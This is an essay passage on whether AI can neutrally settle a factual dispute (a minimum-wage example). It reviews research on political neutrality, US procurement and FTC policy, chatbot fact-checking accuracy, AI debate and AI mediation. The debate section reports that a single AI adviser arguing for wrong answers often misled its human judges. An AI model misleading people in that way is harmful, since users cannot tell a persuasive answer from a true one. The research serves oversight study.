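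A probability alone also doesn't end a dispute. The second premise holds fairly well if "settling" a factual claim means saying how strongly the evidence supports it. But to adjudicate, the AI must also rule that the increase would or wouldn't lead to job losses, or that neither side has proved its case. At a probability of 70%, any of these rulings would require a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and better calibration wouldn't provide one. Ana and Ben would have to agree on a threshold or accept one from somebody with the authority to set it.

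## Whether a politically neutral answer exists

Suppose Ana and Ben agree in advance on a measure of employment, a method and a threshold, and the AI rules that a higher minimum wage would eliminate few jobs. Ana is pleased, but Ben suspects that the company behind the AI trained it to agree with people like her. The third premise of the separation argument requires the ruling to be correct and both parties to have good reason to believe it. Since Ben can't check the estimate himself, he could reasonably ask for evidence that the AI doesn't favour either side.

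Neutrality and accuracy are different. A coin toss is neutral between Ana and Ben but useless as a guide to employment, while an economist with strong left-wing views may have the correct answer. Still, people often distrust a source on politics because it seems slanted, so a good test for slant would remove one of Ben's doubts. People disagree about what the test should measure.

### Rival definitions

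One test of neutrality compares an AI's responses to mirrored requests. A tester asks for an essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and then for an essay against, in otherwise identical words. The tester compares the essays' length, quality of argument and number of caveats, and notes any refusal. The test is easy to run and hard to dispute because nobody has to decide who is right about the minimum wage. But an AI would also pass if it refused both requests, or if it wrote equally convincing essays for and against the claim that smoking causes cancer.

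Another approach requires an answer to cover every reasonable view. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and each added view makes the answer longer.

A stricter definition requires an AI to have no effect on anyone's political opinions. This appeals to people who worry that chatbots will sway elections. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rejects it because the AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. If Ben believes that the increase would eliminate 10% of low-paid jobs, and the best estimate is 1%, giving him the number he asked for will probably change his opinion, so the AI would have to withhold it.

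Stray and his co-authors propose defining a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. The first question is whether any definition of neutrality could succeed.

### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no AI can fully achieve it. A commitment to neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. Moderation is a political position too, so moving to the centre doesn't make an AI neutral. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. For example, if an AI declines to tell voters what a higher minimum wage would do, the current wage may be more likely to stay in place, which suits Ben better than Ana.

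Fisher and her co-authors add that nobody could confirm that an AI was politically neutral, since its effects on politics are uncertain and outsiders can't be sure of its makers' intentions. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because models learn from text and human feedback that may be politically slanted. Their answers vary at random too, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a user a slanted answer.

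Much of this argument concerns neutrality between all views on all questions, but Ana and Ben already accept tolerance and civility, and only want an AI that doesn't favour one of them on the question of jobs. A football referee can be neutral between the teams even though somebody had to choose the rules. The point about silence also depends on whether neutrality concerns aims or effects. Under John Rawls's definition, which Fisher and colleagues quote, a state may not do anything "intended to favor" one comprehensive view of life over another. An AI that withheld a forecast because the evidence was poor could satisfy a rule about intentions, even if its silence helped Ben. The technical obstacles are harder to avoid, because they apply to a single question as much as to politics as a whole.

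Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. They rate each for utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning users' freedom to get the information they choose.

| Technique | What happens | Qualities it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The AI declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
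| Avoidance | It says something related but doesn't answer | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It answers and labels the answer's bias | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives much the same answer whatever background information comes with the question | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an AI that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
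| System transparency | The developer discloses the whole system's bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can use many AIs with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Several of these would not help settle a dispute. Refusal and avoidance leave it unresolved, and reflective neutrality would give Ana and Ben each an AI that reflects their own views. Ben could learn from a label which way the ruling leaned, but probably not how far to correct for it. Uniform neutrality gets the best ratings, though an AI could achieve it by giving everybody the same slanted answer.

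Reasonable pluralism suits questions of value better than questions of fact. Fisher and colleagues warn that it can make a poorly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one. They also point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, in which case an AI would have to include worse information to treat them equally.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues draw on mediation research to argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust. They would rather have AI that opponents can share than separate sources for each camp. Invented approval scores, from 0 to 1, show how their definition works.

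| Answer to "Should the minimum wage go up?" | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the increase | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leans towards the increase | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Gives both sides' arguments | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Declines to answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Argues against the increase | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

Declining to answer has the smallest gap, but both groups prefer the answer with both sides' arguments, so the definition rules out the refusal. The other four answers lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier. None of them could be swapped for another in the table that pleased one side more without pleasing the other side less. If P is the set of answers on the frontier, and s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval of an answer y, the neutral answer is

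the y in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval. In the table, it is the answer that gives both sides' arguments.

To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted either way. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each answered every question without special instructions. For each question, GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. This produced eight answers to each of the 200 questions, or 1,600 in all.

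The team then recruited 7,434 people in the United States. Each stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it. The main measure was how strongly they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 meant agreeing. This table gives the averages over all 20 issues, and how often each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

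| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
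| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The balanced answers did well with both sides. On average, people rated them only 0.06 lower than answers that argued entirely for their own side, and fairness ratings fell by at most 2%. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The typical score was slightly below 0.75, the rating for "I approve".

Some readers were unhappy with balanced answers, though the averages don't show it. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer was balanced instead of taking their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Since balanced answers always gave each side a paragraph, Stray and colleagues think these readers objected to seeing the other side's case at all. One participant complained that school vouchers were simply wrong and that there weren't two sides to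 consider. Someone who sees an issue this way will probably think a neutral answer is a bad one.

Four of the five models' default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap. A general distrust of AI among conservatives can't explain much of this, because the same model's balanced answers had almost no gap. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, though, most of the default answers pleased conservatives more. Grok's average gap was tiny, but its answers leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. They weren't especially popular with either side, and they reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue in 20.

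These gaps measure what readers liked, so they can't show whether an answer was inaccurate or left something out. Participants were rating answers to other people's questions, and someone in the middle of an argument might be less patient with a balanced reply. Approval did fall when the original question was politically or emotionally charged.

### When approval and truth come apart

Suppose the best evidence shows that a minimum wage increase would eliminate very few jobs, and an AI has two candidate answers, both free of false statements. One includes this finding and scores 0.80 with supporters of the increase and 0.50 with opponents. The other omits it and scores 0.70 and 0.68. Both are on the Pareto frontier, so maximum equal approval favours the answer that omits the finding. A truthful AI could give that answer without committing a negligent falsehood, and Ben would not see the fact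 most relevant to his dispute with Ana.

Stray and colleagues accept that approval isn't the same as truth, but they expect their criterion to push AI towards accuracy, because readers should object to weak versions of their own side's case and to misleading arguments for the other side. An answer that misled in Ana's favour would lose Ben's approval, so the criterion would count against it. They point to evidence that partisan motives can help crowds check facts. They also suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. If so, few controversial questions have a plain answer that a two-sided reply would obscure.

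This is plausible for faults that readers can see. Ben will notice if the AI gives his side a feeble argument or insults him. He probably won't notice if an estimate of job losses is wrong by half, especially if the error suits him, and Ana may not know enough to object. He may also give an accurate answer a low rating because he dislikes a figure in it. Stray and colleagues themselves cite the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

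Their experiment can't settle the matter, because they deliberately chose questions of value. They give "do you favor carbon taxes?" as the kind of question they wanted and "is climate change occurring?" as the kind they avoided, and they leave factual controversies to future research. But under the separation argument, the AI would rule only on facts and leave values to politics. The results are therefore encouraging for an AI that explains a dispute to people on both sides, but they provide little evidence about whether Ben would accept a ruling on jobs.

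One of the comments praising the answers does suggest that an unwelcome point doesn't always lower approval. After reading Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage, a participant wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." Nobody has yet measured how common this reaction is when the unwelcome point is a factual finding rather than an argument.

A further problem is how to choose the sides. To avoid picking them by hand, Stray and colleagues suggest an algorithm that divides a population into a fixed number of sides. If an AI could present four, any like-minded group that made up at least a quarter of the population would have its view represented. This gives people a fair share of the answer regardless of how good their evidence is. That may be what neutrality requires on a question of value, but on a question of fact, the answer would include a false belief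 if enough people held it.

### How companies test for slant

AI companies publish their own tests, usually to show that a new model is even-handed. The mirrored requests described earlier suit this purpose because a company can run thousands of pairs and have another model grade the answers. Fisher and colleagues also describe instructions to avoid subjective political questions, which Anthropic has used, and training that rewards a model for avoiding them. Both methods change what the model says, so someone still has to test the result.

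Stray and colleagues criticise the tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for not rigorously defining "bias", "balance" and "neutral". The tests also cover only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and they don't include ratings of the answers by people on each side.

The liberal-conservative divide leaves out much of political opinion. When Stray and colleagues analysed their participants' opinions, views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with people's position on the main left-right scale. A model could therefore strongly favour unions without appearing slanted on a test of that scale. Some older tests gave models a political questionnaire and treated a score of zero as neutral, but zero is only the midpoint of the questionnaire. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it writes when a user asks an open question.

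Another weakness of a company's test, for Ben, is that the company chooses the questions and marks the answers. He would have more reason to trust a test that people who shared his views had helped to design. Even then, a good result would show only that the AI was equally willing to help both sides, not that it was right about jobs. To judge that, he would want to see its record on questions with known answers.

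### The US government's definition

The US government has tried to write neutrality into its contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

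This differs from all the definitions above because it depends mainly on the developer's intentions and on disclosure. An unintended slant from a model's training text might not break the rule about developers, and neither might a deliberate slant that the user could see.

The order has a reasonable case behind it. A government may specify what it buys, and an official who asks a chatbot for facts shouldn't get a hidden political message. The truth-seeking condition also resembles standards that researchers have proposed for truthful AI. But as *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) notes, the order gives one example of a dogma: diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Many supporters of DEI would say that a rule that names only their view as a dogma favors one side.

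The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two conditions but drops the mention of DEI. It required agencies to put the conditions into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Sellers must provide basic documents about a model and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can also ask for a seller's own bias tests, and the guidance gives pairs of political prompts as an example. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

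Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Energy (2026) added the guidance to its procurement instructions in May. Harper reports that on 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing the two conditions and reminded its buyers that compliance was mandatory.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its version after companies complained. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of an earlier draft. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' group, objected that most sellers only use or integrate a model someone else built and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (CGP, 2026).

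GSA's final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

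### Federal protection for "truthful outputs"

The purchasing rules cover only what the government buys. A second, broader executive order, from December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain how that law applies when states require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on 1 July.

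The FTC's proposal applies an old rule against deceptive business practices. Consumers expect an AI system to be objective and accurate, so a company that secretly steers its answers towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that this could include training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. A state law requiring such training would not excuse the company, and the FTC argues that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. A company might avoid a deception charge by telling users truthfully what its model is designed to do.

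The FTC's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had already repealed the rules in question, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

If a company told Ben that its AI gave him the best available estimate of job losses, while secretly training it to understate them, he would have a legitimate complaint. Disclosure would also help with the hidden choices of meaning, measure and threshold described in earlier sections.

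Critics doubt that the FTC can apply the idea without deciding what is true. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, told the FTC that the Constitution protects some uses of AI as speech or editorial activity. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complains that the proposal doesn't identify any deceived consumers.

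In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents people on low incomes, rejects as false the assumption that reducing bias makes an AI less accurate. Suppose a lender's records wrongly list many repaid loans to one ethnic group as unpaid. A model trained on them will underestimate how reliably that group repays, and correcting for this would make the model both less discriminatory and more accurate. In other cases, a company might give up some accuracy to treat groups more equally. Someone would have to examine each system to know which had happened.

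Public comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the Federal Register listed no effective date for the proposal. Its political prospects worsened when Democrats won Congress in November. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, expects their victory to bring new scrutiny of the FTC. The victory also disrupted Republican plans to override state AI laws through legislation.

### Who judges the AI

Evans and colleagues anticipated this kind of conflict in 2021. They wanted institutions to evaluate whether AI systems were truthful, but warned that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. They thought early standards deserved particular care because those standards would set precedents.

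The federal rules show how little someone who captured such an institution would have to change. An official who wanted to punish a model for its findings on the minimum wage could use the same words about accuracy and objectivity that a fair-minded official would use. The power to suspend a model for "other factors" would be enough to make a developer cautious, and users would never see the answers the developer removed as a result. The rules don't prove that anyone has captured such an institution. Courts can review agency actions, companies can object in public, and GSA did retreat from its stricter language.

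Even without government involvement, a company that decides alone what its model treats as neutral could favour its owner's politics, and voters can't remove the owner. If the government is involved, each party has a reason to want limits on the powers it creates, because a rival could win the next election and inherit them.

Neutrality through diversity, the last of Fisher and colleagues' techniques, offers some protection. Ana and Ben could put their question to several AIs from different companies and countries. If systems with different owners and leanings all predicted few job losses, Ben would have better reason to believe the prediction than any single company's test could give him. The agreement would be less convincing if the systems had learned from the same studies or their developers all wanted to sell to the same government. If the AIs disagreed, Ana and Ben would need some other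 way to decide which to believe.

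## How AI has performed as fact-checker, debater and mediator

Ben would have more reason to accept a ruling on jobs if the AI had a good record on questions with known answers. Researchers have begun to build such records by testing AI systems as fact-checkers, debaters in front of a judge, and mediators between people who disagree. The fact-checking results are most relevant to the third premise of the separation argument, which requires the AI to be right and the parties to have good reason to believe it. These results can only be interpreted by comparing them with the record of human fact-checkers, who often disagree with each other.

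### How often human fact-checkers agree

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both had rated only about one statement in ten. On those, they agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less about statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False".

An earlier version of the paper gave a figure for overall agreement. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

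κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two checkers each called half of all claims true and half false, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.52 would then mean that they agreed on 76%.

Some of these disagreements were about how to rate a claim rather than about the facts. Hillary Clinton said in a primary debate that she had never run a negative advertisement about Bernie Sanders. The Post gave the claim one "Pinocchio", roughly "Mostly True", while PolitiFact rated it false. *Study Confirms Fact-Checkers Are In Fact Bad at Their Jobs*, a hostile article on a partisan website, quotes Lim's explanation that ratings often differed because the checkers disagreed about how much an inaccuracy mattered. How much it matters depends partly on what voters ought to care about, so a rating can contain a value judgement even when the claim doesn't.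 The journalism institute Poynter (2017) accepted that assigning a rating is an editorial method rather than a scientific one.

Other comparisons give very different results. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, and found only one real conflict after adjusting for differences between the ratings. The Patriot Post (2024), a conservative opinion site, cites a study in which three fact-checkers gave the same rating to only 49.3% of 207 articles. The results probably depend heavily on how many borderline claims a sample contains and whether "False" and "Mostly False" count as agreement.

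In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler made the more basic criticism that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions. In their view, fact-checkers who do this assume that facts are never open to interpretation, so that a politician who disagrees with them must be lying. Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from news outlets that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented evidence that the main fact-checkers usually reached the same verdict, and argued that they were still useful against plain deception.

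Both sides can be right about different claims. Fact-checkers can agree that a politician misquoted a report and still have no good method for rating "the minimum wage increase will destroy small businesses", which combines a prediction with the vague word "destroy". Ana and Ben's dispute is closer to the second kind of claim.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

Chatbots agree with professional fact-checkers almost as often as the professionals agree with each other. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault and his co-authors, compared ratings of 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. For the versions of Grok that developers can access directly, agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from agreement among the fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites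 newer figures from the same project, based on 188 posts, of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers.

This is a low standard, because if professionals give the same rating only three times in five, a chatbot can match them and still often be wrong. Where the professionals split, there may be no agreed answer for it to match. On 13.6% of the posts that both bots had rated, one called the claim true and the other false. Ana and Ben could therefore each ask a different bot and get opposite rulings about one time in seven.

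Users seem to be choosing fact-checking bots by party. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as human fact-checkers and crowds had done in earlier research. This gives Republicans a reason to suspect the bots of bias, but it doesn't show that they were biased, because the posts may have differed in accuracy.

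Renault and his co-authors also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that the check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, reports that AI fact-checks did more than traditional methods to discourage Republicans from sharing false claims by other Republicans. So an AI can change beliefs about facts across party lines, but people also respond to whose AI it is.

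Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and looked at the top-level posts that users had questioned. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. A bot that can confirm true posts is useful because fact-checkers mostly publish corrections of falsehoods, and Community Notes, X's system of corrections by volunteers, can't display a note that confirms a post. The bot also reaches posts that these systems miss, since only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a visible Community Note.

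Grok gave a "mixed" verdict on 20% of the posts it answered about, and these replies were hard to classify. Two people who sorted 100 of Grok's replies agreed on 99% of those that both had labelled true or false, but on 84% across all the categories, including "mixed". Lim's fact-checkers disagreed over borderline cases in much the same way.

Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. A phrase like "reports indicate" would give a sceptical Ben no good reason to believe the ruling, though someone who already trusted Grok might not mind.

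### Tests with claims known to be false

Other testers start with a claim they have already shown to be false and see whether a chatbot repeats it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots.

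The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, all six pointed out that the premise was wrong, since Russia had shelled it. Meta AI did worse on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

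Chatbots left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google fairly objected that people rarely ask questions like those in the test, which measures resistance to propaganda rather than everyday accuracy.

NewsGuard's own audits found higher failure rates. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The rate had been 35% in August 2025, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*. Over the year before that, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer had fallen from 31% to zero. Answering every question makes a chatbot more useful as an adjudicator, but the chatbots also came to repeat far more falsehoods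 over that year.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok over five months. Many were about pictures and videos. Grok, for instance, said footage of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv. Some errors persisted after correction. Two versions of Gemini still said a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real after Full Fact had published an article about it. The charity didn't report how many questions it had asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its list.

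AI fact-checking also depends on human fact-checking. NPR reports research in which models were much better at judging false stories once fact-checkers' articles had entered their training data. If people stop writing corrections because they can ask a bot, future bots will have less to learn from. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper that found fewer Community Notes, contributors and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from the earlier trend.

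### Whether the claims contained value judgements

None of these tests measured how many claims contained a value judgement, but their methods suggest that very few did. NewsGuard chooses claims that it can prove false, which excludes claims that depend on what is fair or harmful. The answers to questions such as whether a video shows Belfast or who shelled a monastery don't depend on anyone's values.

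The requests on X were more varied. Wack and Warren sorted them into disputes about a stated claim, who said something, or whether an image was real. Almost 90% were about a stated claim, which could be anything from a death toll to "immigration has ruined this city". Grok may have given some of its "mixed" verdicts to claims like the second, but we can't tell how many from the coding.

A test in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* probably includes more value judgements. Researchers asked 15 language models to rate over 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. A model could have every relevant fact and still choose "Half True" where PolitiFact chose "Mostly False", because it gave less weight to a detail the claim left out. Scoring that rating as an error treats PolitiFact's editorial judgement as the truth.

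The results therefore apply best to the simplest parts of Ana and Ben's dispute, such as whether the warehouse pays $11 an hour. They don't apply to whether the jobs are exploitative. They are also a poor guide to how well an AI would assess the minimum wage's effect on employment, even though that question is factual. In these tests, somebody had already established the answer, and the chatbot had to find it and recognise a good source. Economists haven't agreed on the employment effect, so the AI would have to work out an answer itself.

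### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Debate is a method for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more than the people using them. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one. The method appeals to Ben because each system would look for mistakes in the other's case, so he wouldn't have to trust either.

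Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 whose answers experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Of the 68 judges, 34 held mainstream views about the disease and 34 were sceptics. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them before deciding again.

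In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Each method had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
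| All | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points is how much more accurate mainstream judges ended up after debate than after consulting a single adviser, so it partly reflects how badly the single adviser served them. For sceptics, the same difference was 4.7 points and wasn't statistically significant.

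The single adviser often persuaded judges even when it was wrong, which is a reason for caution about AI adjudication. Of the judges who started with the right answer, only 49.3% kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. When the adviser was right and the judge was wrong, 74.7% of judges changed their minds. A truthful AI wouldn't argue for the wrong answer, but a user who hears only one confident system may not be able to tell whether it is truthful. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

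A larger experiment found a similar pattern with different topics and a newer model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The experiment had 507 participants, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). In groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

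Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time, and 57.6% isn't far above that. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one fact would help people with a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was far from statistically significant, so it only weakly supports their view that the benefit carries over. Results were mixed when weaker AI models replaced people as judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance.

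These experiments changed people's views about facts, even among people who started with a strong contrary belief. They can't show that debate works on claims that contain value judgements, because the researchers could only score the judges on claims with a correct answer, such as "cloth masks block less than surgical masks". A claim like "mask mandates were worth it" may not have one. Debate might still help with mixed claims by exposing unstated choices, though neither experiment tested this. For example, if an AI arguing for Ana used a relative poverty line without saying so, its opponent would have a strong incentive to point it out.

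### The Habermas Machine

A mediator doesn't have to decide who is right. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
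2. A language model drafts several statements that try to express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best.
4. The members rate the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members choose again.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the questions mixed facts with values. If Ana and Ben moved closer together on the minimum wage, we couldn't tell whether one had learned something about jobs or had come to care more about the other's concerns. The system also didn't check facts, so a popular statement could rest on a mistake the whole group shared.

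Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that popularity is the wrong test. People may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the AI may have found wording vague enough for everyone to accept, and rankings can't tell these apart. He recommends the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "low pay is an insult to workers", and rank several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their considerations are and how similar their policy rankings are. Then

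index = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two similarities.

Suppose the correlation between Ana's and Ben's considerations is 0.6, but the correlation between their policy rankings is only 0.1. The gap is 0.5, so the index is 0. After talking, they realise that they weigh job losses very differently, and the correlation between their considerations falls to 0.2. Their policy rankings haven't changed, so the gap is now 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. The higher index reflects that their reasons now explain their disagreement about policy.

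This measure is better suited than a measure of agreement to disputes in which facts and values are intertwined, because nobody has to give up a value to improve the score. It doesn't measure accuracy, though, so a group could get a perfect score while sharing a false belief about jobs.

### AI groups talking to each other

Flechtner applied the index to groups of five AI agents that discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the 1,980 runs left out the discussion as a control. The agents were polite and gave reasons for their views, and their discussions scored about as high as human ones on an automated measure. But even when the prompt described the standards of good deliberation, their index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies.

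The gains were largest on practical questions. The index rose by 0.24 on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. The agents' starting opinions were, on average, about a third as far apart as people's. Mixing models from different companies helped only a little. This gives Ben reason to be cautious about treating agreement among several AIs as independent confirmation.

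In a pilot of 60 runs, Flechtner gave the agents different personas based on real participants' answers. The agents' opinions became more varied than people's, but the index still didn't improve. People in the assemblies had mostly moved closer together on which policies they preferred, whereas the agents moved closer together on which considerations they accepted but kept their policy preferences.

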